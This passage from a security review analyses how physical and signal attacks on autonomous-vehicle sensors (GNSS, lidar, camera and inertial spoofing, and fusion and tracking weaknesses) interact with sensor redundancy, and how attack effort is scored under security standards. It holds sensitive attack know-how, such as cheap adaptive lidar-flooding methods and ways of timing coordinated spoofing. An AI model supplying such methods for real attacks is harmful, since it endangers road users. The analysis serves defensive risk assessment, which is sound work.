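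*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes a broader check that compares the movement implied by the satellite data with what the cameras and vehicle sensors register. It should expose a false turn, or a position that stays frozen while the car moves. But a car that slides 2 metres sideways over half a minute makes no obvious manoeuvre, so such a check might miss the drift unless it also measured lane position precisely.

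Lidar is not an entirely safe reference either. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes laser signals that cause errors in lidar-based localisation large enough to force a vehicle off the road. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) demonstrated a stronger version that works even in surroundings with many distinctive features, which might be expected to protect against such attacks. An attacker with a suitable laser might therefore not have to wait for the lidar to become uncertain, but would have to operate two devices together.

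### Errors after fusion

Once the car has combined its sensor data, a single chain of software usually processes the result. Khan and colleagues describe the fusion program as a new dependency, because an attacker can target the way it resolves conflicts between sensors. The same applies to the tracking and prediction programs that follow.

The rule that makes tracking software ignore brief false detections can also make it ignore a real object. Suppose the software requires detections in three out of five frames before it accepts an object. If the sensors detect a car in 90 per cent of frames, independently each time, the tracker confirms it in 99 per cent of five-frame periods. If an attack reduces detection to 10 per cent of frames, the tracker confirms it in only 0.9 per cent. In the remaining periods, a sensor may have detected the car, but the tracker discards the detection as a false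 alarm.

This probably contributed to the collisions in the drone experiment. When Zhu and colleagues fed their perception results into Apollo's planning software, the vehicle stopped 8 metres short of the target car without the attack and hit it in both scenes with the attack. The sensors had detected the car in a few frames at close range, but the researchers explain that tracking software may dismiss such sporadic detections.

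Zhang and colleagues note that tracking can also sustain a ghost by filling the gaps between its appearances. Prediction software may then forecast that the ghost will enter the car's path, even if the ghost appears to move only slightly between frames. Suppose a ghost vehicle in the next lane appears to move 5 centimetres sideways towards the car's path in every frame. At ten frames a second, that is half a metre per second, so a program predicting three seconds ahead will place the ghost 1.5 metres closer to the car's path.

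There is less evidence for this route than for the others. Zhang and colleagues traced it by working out, mainly from published attacks on individual parts, how errors pass from one program to the next. They identified 12 neglected routes of attack this way and supported several with small experiments, but their method does not estimate success rates.

Adding a fourth sensor would not help much if its detections went through the same tracker. A separate channel with its own tracking and prediction would help more, as in Mobileye's design, which has two complete models of the surroundings. An emergency brake that responds to unfiltered detections would be simpler, but it would react to more false detections. A compromise might be to let a few isolated detections slow the car without stopping it.

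### Creating a common cause or exploiting one

Cao and colleagues' cone makes different sensors fail together through a common cause that would otherwise hardly ever occur. The attack on Apollo's positioning instead exploits moments when the protection is already weak. Developers can reduce these weak periods with better sensors and maps, but such improvements don't stop an object designed to defeat those sensors in clear weather.

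Even for natural weakness, the gain is mostly in the attacker's waiting time. In the four-minute drive, 14 per cent of the ten-second stretches were weak enough for an error of more than 2 metres. If weak stretches occurred independently, an attacker who followed the car for two minutes would meet at least one with probability

1 − 0.86¹² = 0.84

If the developer made weak stretches ten times rarer, the probability would fall to 0.16, but it would return to 0.82 for an attacker who followed the car for 20 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because weak stretches probably cluster in places such as a road with few landmarks, where an attacker who knew the road could wait.

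The two kinds of attack can overlap. For example, an attacker can use a laser to make the lidar position estimate unreliable, then exploit that weakness with false satellite signals. Using physically different sensors protects against some shared causes of failure in both kinds of attack. A printed pattern does not change lidar points, and noise in lidar position estimates need not affect a camera. But sensor diversity does not protect against causes in the scene, in shared inputs such as the clock, or in the software that receives data from all the sensors.

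Different types of sensors can still share weaknesses in their hardware. Xiao and colleagues point out that most sensors, whatever they measure, contain similar amplifiers, filters, converters and wiring, which can respond to signals they were not designed to receive. For instance, a wire can act as an antenna and pass radio interference into the measurement. One transmission might in principle disturb two quite different sensors, though not necessarily equally, because a wire picks up interference best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, and two sensors will rarely have identical wiring.

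## How to measure the effort a second sensor adds

The effort needed to defeat several redundant components varies widely, even within one system such as the internet's 13 root name servers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if every server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker who wants to control them all has to guess 13 passwords, which takes 13 times the work of guessing one. If the servers all share a software defect, attacking the other 12 takes very little extra work. If one corrupted server can quietly subvert the rest, a single break-in is enough, and the extra servers make matters worse because the attacker can pick the weakest of the 13.

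A second sensor can multiply an attacker's effort, add a little to it or add nothing. Effort here means the time, money, skill, equipment, access and exposure needed for a given chance of success. The increase is very different for an attacker who will accept a small chance than for one who wants certainty.

### Searching for two keys

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated the increase in effort for an industrial motor. Three sensors measure the motor's position and send encrypted readings over three separate wires to a controller, which takes a vote. An attacker who taps the wires can record some messages and try keys on them elsewhere, for years if necessary, because the keys are built into the hardware and never change. With two of the three keys, the attacker can forge a majority of the readings and make the motor behave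 dangerously.

Nobody can search through all the keys of a good modern cipher. Gashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows of some flaw, such as a careless way of generating keys, that leaves only T possibilities. If all three channels use the same key, an attacker who makes t tries finds it with probability t/T. If each channel has its own key, the attacker needs two, and for t up to T

P(two keys found) ≈ (t/T)²/2

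The attacker finds the first key with probability t/T and then has, on average, half the tries left for the second.

To reach the same chance of success as with one key, the attacker needs √(2T/t) times as many tries, where t is the number that one key would have taken. With a million possible keys, the figures are:

| Chance of success | Tries for one key | Tries for two keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
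| 0.02% | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 632,000 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

(The square-root formula holds for chances up to 50 per cent. Above that, the ratio stays between about 1.7 and 2.)

A second key therefore helps most where one key already gives fair protection. If an attacker can search most of the possible keys, a second key at most doubles the work. The result is still attractive to a designer, who can keep the chance of a forged majority below one in a million by keeping the chance of finding any one key below about 1.4 in 1,000.

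This resembles the arithmetic for independent accidents, where two-out-of-three voting fails with a probability of about 3p² if each channel fails with probability p. The formula for an attacker has a factor of ½ instead of 3. Accidents threaten all three channels at the same time, but an attacker has to divide a single set of tries between channels.

The attacker's best strategy is to search one channel until they find its key, then start on another. After r wrong keys, the next try on the same channel succeeds with probability 1/(T − r), compared with 1/T on a fresh channel. Dividing the tries equally among the three channels in advance gives a chance of only about (t/T)²/3. Some of those tries go to a third key the attacker doesn't need, and the attacker can't move tries left over from an early success to another channel.

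An attacker who only wants to read one sensor's messages therefore gains nothing from the variety of keys. The best chance of finding one key is t/T whether the three keys are the same or different. Gashi and colleagues had expected a trade-off here, because extra channels often give an eavesdropper more places to listen.

### A flaw in every channel

All this depends on the attacker having to search for each key separately. If all three channels use an encryption product with a flaw that immediately reveals any key, using different keys adds almost nothing to the attacker's effort.

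Even a small chance of a flaw in all the channels can remove most of the benefit of different keys. If an attacker's tries give a 2 per cent chance of finding one key and a 0.02 per cent chance of finding two, different keys make success 100 times less likely. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker knows of a flaw in all the channels, the chances of success rise to about 3 per cent and 1.02 per cent, and different keys make success only about three times less likely. The shared flaw has the same effect here as the shared fraction β did in accidental failures.

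Designers can buy encryption from several manufacturers to guard against this. Gashi and colleagues model the choice by assuming that some fraction of the products on the market contains a fatal flaw known to the attacker. Suppose the fraction is one in ten and the market is large:

| Products used in the three channels | Attacker controls the vote | Attacker can read at least one channel |
|---|---|---|
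| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 19% |
| Three | 2.8% | 27% |

Buying a second product does not protect the vote, because one of the two products has to serve two of the three channels, and a flaw in that product gives the attacker a majority. The same would apply to a car that follows the majority of three detectors if two of them run software with the same exploitable weakness.

A third product protects the vote but makes it more likely that some channel is open to a spy. Gashi and colleagues calculate that, when flaws are rare, three products reduce the overall risk only if a forged majority would do more than twice as much harm as a leak, which is probably true of most machines that can injure people. If more than half of the products on the market are flawed, using three makes even the vote less secure.

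### Where sensors differ from keys

The square-root formula does not apply directly to a camera and a lidar, because it assumes that every try takes the same effort and that the attacker's chance of success rises steadily with the number of tries. Someone designing an object to mislead the sensors improves each version on the last, and may fail for months before finding a design that works nearly every time. Gashi and colleagues note that other relations between effort and success could replace the one they assume, but nobody appears to have measured one for sensors.

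A second difference is that developing an attack can be expensive while repeating it is cheap. The following figures are invented. They assume that an attack on one sensor takes 1,000 hours to develop and 2 hours to carry out, and that an attack on two sensors takes twice as long in both respects:

| Hours per attack | One sensor | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| A single attack | 1,002 | 2,004 |
| Average over 100 attacks | 12 | 24 |
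| By someone who has the instructions | 2 | 4 |

The second sensor doubles the effort in every row, but it adds 1,002 hours in the first row and only 2 in the last. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how much protection the sensor gives.

Evaluators of smartcards, such as bank cards, already make this distinction. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, requires them to rate "identification" (working out an attack and showing that it works) separately from "exploitation" (repeating it on another card). They assume a different attacker repeats the attack using full instructions. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

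Under one of the rules, which fits cars rather well, exploitation earns no points for difficulty if all cards contain the same master key and an attacker has already extracted it. Cars of one model that run the same perception software are similar, because an object that one car misses is likely to be missed by the others. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposals to choose at random among equivalent software components when installing each system, so that an attack on one would not necessarily work on the next. For cars, this would mean maintaining and validating several perception programs, which would surely be expensive.

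To hide an obstacle from a camera and a lidar, an attacker also has to make both sensors miss it in the same few seconds, whereas the searches for two keys can take place years apart because a key found last year still works today. Zhang and colleagues analyzed attacks with physical objects and found that a collision requires both sensors to miss the object at close range and with few interruptions.

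The effort needed to deceive the second sensor may depend on how the attacker deceived the first. Gashi and colleagues assume that finding one key doesn't help an attacker find the next, though they say this could be false in practice. With sensors, an attacker who has worked out how the car's fusion software behaves can reuse that knowledge, which makes the second sensor easier to deceive. But if one object has to mislead both sensors, its shape and material must work against both, and deceiving the pair may take more effort than two separate attacks combined.

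### Keeping a first success

Suppose an attack has two steps and a try at either succeeds one time in ten. An attacker who can complete the first step, keep the result and then work on the second needs ten tries for each on average, or 20 in all. An attacker who must succeed at both in the same try has a chance of

1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

and needs 100 tries on average. With three steps, the averages are 30 and 1,000. In general, k steps that each succeed with probability p take k/p tries if successes last and 1/pᵏ if they do not.

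After 20 tries, the attacker who keeps the first success has a 61 per cent chance of having finished, compared with 18 per cent for the other attacker. If a single try can test both steps and the attacker learns the result of each, the average number of tries falls further, to about 15.

An attacker has to recognise a success to keep it. In the motor example, every message contains a checksum so that the controller can detect forgeries. The attacker can use the same checksum to confirm that a key is right, and Gashi and colleagues point out that their sequential strategy depends on this confirmation. Someone attacking a car could get similar confirmation by buying or renting the same model and checking each sensor's output separately.

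This kind of practice prevents only the failures that occur because the attacker doesn't know which pattern works. If nine patterns in ten fail and the tenth always works, the attacker can find a working pattern for each sensor at home and use both on the road. But a pattern may instead fail nine times in ten because of changing light, wind or the car's exact path. Practice then helps little, and the chance of deceiving both sensors remains one in 100 on every approach. Most real attacks presumably lie between these extremes. If practice raises the chance of deceiving each sensor from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of deceiving both rises from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average number of attempts needed on the road falls from 100 to about 1.2.

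An attacker without a test car has to judge whether an attack worked from how the target behaves, which depends on the fusion rule. If the rule accepts a report from either sensor, the car still brakes for an obstacle that only one sensor has missed, so the attacker cannot tell whether the attack fooled one sensor or neither. If the car instead halts whenever its sensors disagree, the attacker learns that one was fooled, but the halt also alerts the operator, who can search the recordings for the cause.

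The number of tries matters more because failed attempts risk discovery. Suppose each try that achieves nothing new has a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught. An attacker who can keep a first success then completes both steps before being caught about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for one who needs both steps at once. A defender can lower the attacker's odds by hiding partial successes or by noticing more of the failures. Logging every disagreement between sensors helps the defender notice failures without revealing anything to a person at the roadside.

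### Rating attacks by points

Evaluators seldom have probabilities like these, so they rate what an attack requires. The Common Criteria are an international framework for certifying the security of computer products. Their handbook for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calls the effort behind an attack its "attack potential" and lists five factors:

- the time it takes to find and exploit the weakness
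- the attacker's technical expertise
- knowledge of how the product is designed and operated
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker needs
- equipment

Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, offers the same method as one way to judge how feasible an attack is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) summarises the standard's four grades, which run from "high" feasibility, for attacks that take little effort, to "very low". Analysts then combine the grade with the harm the attack could do, which gives a risk level from 1 to 5.

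Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, published ratings of several dozen attacks under this standard. They used the following points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge | Black-box 0, grey-box 5, white-box 11 |
| Access | Within 100 m 0, within 10 m 1, within 1 m 4, within 10 cm or through the car's software 10 |
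| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Kühr and colleagues left out time because they thought it would be misleading for attacks on hardware. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested each attack. Omitting a factor makes attacks look easier unless the thresholds are also lowered.

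One of the rated attacks alters both camera and lidar data. It received the lowest risk level, 1, although it could do severe harm with standard equipment. Another attack, which alters only camera images, received a 4. Most of the difference is explained by the camera-lidar attack's reliance on a good deal of inside knowledge of the system, which the camera-only attack doesn't require. Both attacks require getting into the car's software first, and this step earns ten points whichever data the attack changes. The camera-lidar attack's lower rating is therefore probably not evidence for the value of a second sensor.

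The number of sensors is not one of the five factors, so a second sensor raises the score only if the attacker then needs more time, another specialist, inside knowledge, closer access or rarer equipment. By the points above, a printed patch that an expert designs with white-box knowledge and places within 10 metres scores 18, or medium feasibility. A printed object that neither camera nor lidar detects could also score 18, since it may need only the same expert and knowledge. If an evaluator counted the 3D printer as specialised equipment, the score would be 22 and the feasibility low.

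An attack on two sensors should be rated as a whole, because adding separate scores overstates the effort. Under ENISA's guidance, smartcard evaluators rate the complete attack and upgrade the equipment to "bespoke" if the two parts need clearly different specialised test equipment. For a car, a black-box attack on a camera by an expert within 10 metres, using specialised equipment, scores 11, and a similar attack on a lidar also scores 11. Applying ENISA's rule to the pair and allowing for a second specialist gives 8 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 16, one grade harder than a single sensor, whereas adding the two scores would give 22, two grades harder. On ENISA's own scale, the upgrade adds two points for identification and two for exploitation, and a product needs 31 points for the top rating. Using two very different sensors might therefore add one grade, but the rules add no further equipment points if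 the attacker has to combine three kinds of equipment instead of two.

Evaluators can also disagree widely. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the same car standard to a camera-based perception system, using verbal grades without points. They rated a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high risk, and gave it medium feasibility because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. Kühr and colleagues had put a similar sticker attack in their low-risk group, partly because it required white-box knowledge. The attacks were not identical, but the gap seems to come mainly from what each team thought an attacker would find difficult.

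### What adding points leaves out

The Common Criteria handbook describes its example values as "not mathematically proven" and states that they may need adjusting for a particular technology. It also states that the factors are not independent. An attacker can often substitute better equipment or more expertise for time, and evaluators are supposed to consider the combination that requires less effort when rating the exploitation of an attack. A score for one way of carrying out an attack may therefore overstate the effort needed if another way would take less.

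*PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the car standard for fixing the weights in advance, which prevents analysts from adapting them to a vehicle's networks and can produce misleading results. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure digital devices, notes that smartcard evaluators use different tables and points from the general method and separate identification from exploitation. The car industry could presumably develop its own tables and points for sensors, but it would need data on how much effort real attacks take.

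Adding points has another weakness that matters especially for sensor diversity. ENISA's scale gives an attack one point if it takes up to a day to develop, two for up to a week and three for up to a month. Each extra point stands for several times as much work, so points behave roughly like logarithms, and adding them resembles multiplying difficulties. That may be reasonable for expertise and equipment, each of which reduces the number of people who could attempt the attack. But the hours spent on two sensors add rather than multiply. On this scale, doubling the development time from two days to four adds no points, while doubling it from three weeks to six adds two.

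The scores also don't distinguish between 20 tries and 100. An evaluator who knows that an attacker must deceive two sensors at once can account for this only indirectly, by estimating a longer time or a smaller window of opportunity.

ENISA lets evaluators override the sum. If an attack would take too long to be useful, they call it "not practical", and the product gets the top rating against that attack regardless of its other points. The time limit depends on the case. An attack that takes a week to extract a bank card's individual key is useless if the bank blocks lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the whole system shares the key. For a car, the limit might be how long each version of the perception software stays in use, provided that the next version stops the attack. A second sensor could make an attack impractical by pushing its development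 time past that limit.

### When a higher cost deters

A rating measures what an attack would require, not whether anyone will attempt it. The Common Criteria handbook treats motivation separately and says that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from motivation. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the necessary skill and equipment, but someone who already has them may have no reason to attack.

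In the key search, how much a second key deters an attacker depends on the attacker's resources. An attacker who can keep searching until they succeed needs T/2 tries on average to find one key and T to find two. The second key therefore doubles the expected effort. Among attackers who weigh effort against gain, it deters only those for whom success is worth between one and two times the effort of finding a single key.

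The effect on an attacker with a small budget is much greater. Suppose the attacker can spend €1,000, which buys a 2 per cent chance of finding one key. The attack is worth trying if success would bring more than €50,000. If the attacker needs two keys, the same money buys a 0.02 per cent chance of finding both, and success would have to bring more than €5 million.

A second key can reduce the danger to a valuable target even when it doesn't deter the attacker. Gashi and colleagues conclude that diversity helps most against attackers who will accept a small chance of success, and such attackers tend to choose valuable targets. These attackers are also the hardest to deter. If a successful attack is worth €10 million, a 0.02 per cent chance of success is worth €2,000 and still justifies spending €1,000. The attacker goes ahead, but is 100 times less likely to succeed than with one key.

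That reduction may not be enough if there are many attackers, or if one attacker can try many targets. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is practically certain to succeed. At 0.02 per cent, the chance of at least one success is still 18 per cent. An attacker who needs only one success, such as a crash that makes headlines, can keep trying as long as each attempt takes little effort and failures go unnoticed.

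Attackers who don't care which car they target can also look for an easier one. Gashi and colleagues count this as a benefit to the designer, whose system is no longer the target. It may not benefit the public if the attacker moves on to an older model with fewer sensors.

A second sensor can even make some attacks easier. If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, a robber who just wants it to stop will deceive whichever sensor is easier to fool. Suppose that deceiving the camera takes 1,000 hours of preparation and deceiving the new sensor takes 100. A saboteur who wants the car to accept a false picture of the road now needs 1,100 hours instead of 1,000, which would hardly deter a determined one, while the robber needs only 100.

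## Equipment, coordination and physical access in practice

Researchers have evaluated few published attacks under sensor fusion, so these attacks provide little evidence of how much extra equipment, knowledge and access a second sensor demands. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks, of which only four were evaluated under fusion. Khan and colleagues found seven studies of attacks on fusion among their 48, and cite only four that compromise several sensors in a coordinated way.

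The small number of published joint attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are difficult or expensive. Khan and colleagues argue that anyone attacking fusion must synchronise attacks on several sensors, which takes expensive hardware, advanced simulators or access to commercial vehicles, but they don't measure any of this. Some of the obstacles they list also affect researchers more than attackers. Few research groups combine signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and most cannot afford closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests. A criminal needs only one attack that works on one kind of car, and has no use for a controlled experiment.

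### Precision, continuity and closeness

Zhang and colleagues describe three requirements for turning a false sensor reading into a crash or an emergency stop: precision (producing the intended error accurately), continuity (maintaining it over successive frames) and closeness (placing it near enough to the car to force a reaction). All three are usually harder to meet if the attacker must deceive two sensors by separate means.

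For a ghost, precision means that both sensors must report the false object in the same place. Suppose a late-fusion program compares two boxes of equal size and width w, one of them shifted sideways by a distance d. The overlap ratio described earlier is then

(w − d) / (w + d)

If the program requires a ratio of at least one half, the shift can be no more than a third of the width, or 20 centimetres for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide. An attacker who only has to deceive one sensor can be much less exact, because a ghost half a metre to the side may stop the car just as well.

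An attack is also less precise when the attacker knows little about the target. For example, Li and colleagues' attack on lidar through false satellite signals uses the victim's own lidar data, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that it is feasible. A joint attack may require this kind of knowledge about two sensors.

Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames. Two attacks that each work in 94 per cent of frames would work together in only 88 per cent if their failures were independent, which is below that threshold. Over longer runs the difference grows, since an attack that works in 90 per cent of frames has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in ten frames in a row, and two such attacks together have a 12 per cent chance. Tracking software can bridge some breaks in a ghost, so the attacker may not need to succeed in every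 frame. But even against a single prediction program, one group of researchers found it much harder to sustain errors over six frames than to cause an error in one frame.

Attacks are harder when the target object is close, because it fills more of the sensor's view. The number of lidar points and camera pixels on an object grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance, so an object at 10 metres has about 16 times as many as the same object at 40. In one lidar study that Zhang and colleagues cite, researchers hid an object as close as 5 metres away, but their method worked less well at shorter distances. It is also harder to distort a camera's view of a close object with lasers or strong light. A joint attack on lidar and camera has to overcome both problems at once.

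These barriers are a useful checklist, but they do not measure effort. Zhang and colleagues assigned the ratings by judgement. Two experts assessed each attack separately and then settled their differences. When 15 other specialists reviewed the method, only 53 per cent approved of how it represents uncertainty, which was the method's lowest score.

An attacker can also make the system mislabel a car, which Zhang and colleagues think generally takes less precision and continuity than hiding the car completely. In a small experiment on recorded data, they made a nearby car's label flip to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software had discarded the car's history, and the prediction program no longer forecast its movement.

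### The "Cross-Modal Phantom"

The most direct test of coordinated spoofing appears to be strong evidence against sensor fusion. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) describe an attacker who uses an infrared projector to make the camera software detect a pedestrian or a car, and a second device to add matching false points to the lidar data. They report success in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 per cent).

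Khan and Hasan simulated the attack without building either device. They inserted pictures of objects into recorded KITTI images and clusters of points into the matching lidar data, at random plausible positions 20 to 40 metres ahead. Half the scenes received a false car and half a false pedestrian. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object with a confidence above 0.5 and its box overlapped the intended position. The success rate was 88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians, although the average confidence for successful pedestrian attempts was only 0.56.

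It is doubtful that the camera data affected these results. The paper describes an early-fusion design that attaches image features to each lidar point before the PointPillars network detects objects. But standard PointPillars uses only lidar, as a survey by Khan and colleagues, including Hasan, also says. The experiment used a pre-trained PointPillars model, and the paper does not explain how that model learned to use image features. Khan and Hasan projected the lidar points onto the image, which aligns the two kinds of data but does not make a lidar network use the image.

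Khan and Hasan do not report results for the same 400 scenes with only the false points or with only the false picture. These controls would have shown how much the attack depended on deceiving the camera. If the points alone had succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, the camera would have provided no protection and the attacker would have gained nothing from deceiving it. If the points alone had rarely worked, as in Hallyburton and colleagues' simple lidar attack on most of their fusion networks, the matching picture would have accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

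The paper also doesn't report how often the detector finds real cars and pedestrians at the same distances. The phantoms came from a library of real objects in KITTI training scenes, and the detector may have been trained on some of them. A good detector should find realistic objects even if they weren't in the original recording, so part of the 85.5 per cent may reflect the detector's normal performance.

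The figure is best read as the chance that this detector accepts a ghost once the attacker has already delivered convincing data. To estimate success on the road, one would have to multiply it by the chance of delivering them. If the attacker had an even chance of producing the picture, of producing the points and of aligning the two, and these chances were independent, the overall rate would be

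0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.855 = 0.11

The even chances are invented, but the real ones could well be lower. Both signals have to arrive within the same fusion cycle. Khan and colleagues, whose survey outlines the same attack, put the permitted difference at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so the attacker has to keep adjusting both devices as the car approaches. The attacker also has to estimate how the car's camera and lidar are aligned.

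The survey lists further physical effects that the simulation left out. Haze and sunlight weaken a projected pattern, too much power overloads the camera's pixels, and car cameras have filters that block most infrared light. A false lidar echo has to arrive at exactly the right time. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that they have not shown the attack to be feasible outside a simulation, and say the next step is to build the hardware.

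Some attackers may not need the projector. In Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack, a real vehicle provides the camera image and the attacker adds only lidar points. The attacker operates one device instead of two, but depends on a real vehicle being in the right direction.

### Randomised lidar pulses

Lidar design can make false points harder to produce. A false echo's arrival time determines how far away the point appears, at 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, false echoes timed for regular pulses produce points up to 15 metres from where the attacker wanted them. The error varies from point to point, so the points scatter instead of forming the shape of a car.

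Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidar models. With improved equipment they injected more than 6,000 false points in chosen shapes, whereas earlier studies had injected at most about 200. But they could do this on only one model, the older VLP-16, which most of the earlier research had used. Studies that assume an attacker can draw any shape in the lidar data, including *Cross-Modal Phantom*, are therefore a poor guide to newer lidars.

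Randomised timing gives much less protection against attacks that hide real objects. The attacker can flood the receiver with pulses that drown out the true echoes, without knowing when the lidar fires. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used this method to remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. An earlier method had hidden only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds.

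Some lidars also mark their pulses with a "fingerprint" and reject echoes that lack it. Fingerprinting reduced the flooding attack's success rate to 2.1 per cent. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then designed an adaptive version that concentrates on the moments when the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). On three commercial lidars with fingerprinting, the adaptive version removed at least 96 per cent of the points within a limited field of view.

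The adaptive attack requires rough knowledge of the lidar's scanning and a receiver to observe it, whose parts cost $36. Fingerprinting therefore added little to the price of the equipment, though defeating it took new research. A more elaborate fingerprint might be harder to defeat, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that it would require more laser power, which could endanger eyes or shorten the lidar's range.

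Work from 2026 mostly supports this division between ghosts and hidden objects. *D-SLAMSpoof*, the attack on lidar-based positioning, depends on a known scan pattern, and the paper recommends lidars with randomised pulses as a defence. By contrast, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that neither randomisation nor fingerprinting reliably prevents a lidar from missing pedestrians, and proposes recovering the lost points with a neural network. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) instead proposes a new chip, whose design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings for each pulse.

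In a car with a camera and a randomised lidar, the two defences complement each other. Randomisation makes it hard for an attacker to add false objects of a chosen shape to the lidar data, and the camera can still detect a real object that the attacker has removed from that data.

### Tests at speed

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing only over short distances. Of the eight earlier physical studies that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list, none spoofed a lidar from more than 15 metres away, and the fastest target moved at 5 km/h. Aiming was a large part of the difficulty, because a one-degree error misses a target 100 metres away by 1.7 metres.

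Their own system tracks the lidar automatically from the roadside. It attacked a car travelling at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away, and hid objects from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, a car takes about 5.4 seconds to go from 110 to 20 metres away, so the system kept its aim over many successive lidar frames.

The test also shows that an attacker can avoid part of the closeness barrier, because the object only has to stay hidden until the car can no longer stop. From 60 km/h, stopping within 20 metres takes a deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking even if the computer reacts instantly. The adaptive attack on lidars with fingerprinting succeeded every time down to 40 metres. If such a lidar detected the object again at that point, the car would need only half the deceleration, so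 fingerprinting might prevent the collision even though the attack had worked at longer range.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driving under the control of Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized object and drove into it. They ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to avoid injuries and damage. The vehicle had a VLP-32c, an older lidar without the newer protections. Other tests reached 60 km/h, but no single test combined high speed, a modern lidar and a vehicle that drove itself.

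The attacker also had favourable conditions, because the researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar of known height. They attacked only the lidar, so we can't tell from the results how many of the hidden objects a camera or radar would have detected. Still, the increase from 5 to 60 km/h shows that estimates of an attacker's effort can become outdated within a few years.

*SLAMSpoof* also reports a test on a moving target, which it describes as the first real-world spoofing of a lidar-equipped robot's positioning during long-distance travel. However, a robot is easier to follow than a car on a main road, and this attack also targeted the lidar.

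There is less evidence from commercial systems. The news aggregator daily.dev summarises a study of traffic-sign recognition in commercial vehicles, in which some published attacks reached 100 per cent success against particular functions but did not work generally. A major reason was that the systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so hiding a sign after detection may have no effect. Testing an attack only on a detector would not have revealed this software feature.

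Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from Apollo. One published attack uses small detection errors to make prediction software expect a parked car to move. The attack might have no effect on Apollo, which does not predict the path of an object that is moving too slowly. In such cases, a safeguard that needs no extra sensor defeats the attack, and someone comparing cars with different numbers of sensors could wrongly credit the sensors.

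### Inertial sensors that respond to different sounds

Many inertial sensors contain tiny moving parts that vibrate strongly at one frequency, called the resonant frequency. Sound at that frequency can make the sensor report movement that isn't happening. Xiao and colleagues note that different types of inertial sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect another nearby.

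An attacker who wants to disturb both sensors has to learn two frequencies and produce two tones at once. If a loudspeaker divides its power equally between the tones, the sound pressure and effective range of each fall by a factor of √2. Xiao and colleagues report acoustic attacks from up to 7.7 metres away, and dividing the power would reduce that range to about 5.4 metres. This estimate assumes that both sensors are equally sensitive and that sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance.

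The extra cost may be small. Xiao and colleagues put the price of equipment for acoustic attacks on such sensors at under $100 to a few thousand dollars, and a second tone might not need a second loudspeaker. Knowledge and access are probably greater obstacles. An attacker must find the resonant frequencies beforehand, typically on an identical device, then bring fairly bulky equipment close to a moving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues add that background noise, mounting and shielding all affect the result.

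Flight controllers in the Pixhawk family, common in drones, already contain several inertial sensors with different resonance characteristics. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several moving elements with different resonant frequencies into one sensor, so that at least one keeps working during an attack. Such diversity does not protect against interference that travels through shared power or signal cables, because it can reach all the redundant sensors. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have hardly explored coordinated attacks on satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

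### Devices and passive objects

Most of the difficulties of coordination come from transmitting signals to a moving car, which a passive object does not require. The table compares a lidar spoofer, the two-device attack from *Cross-Modal Phantom* and an object designed to mislead several sensors:

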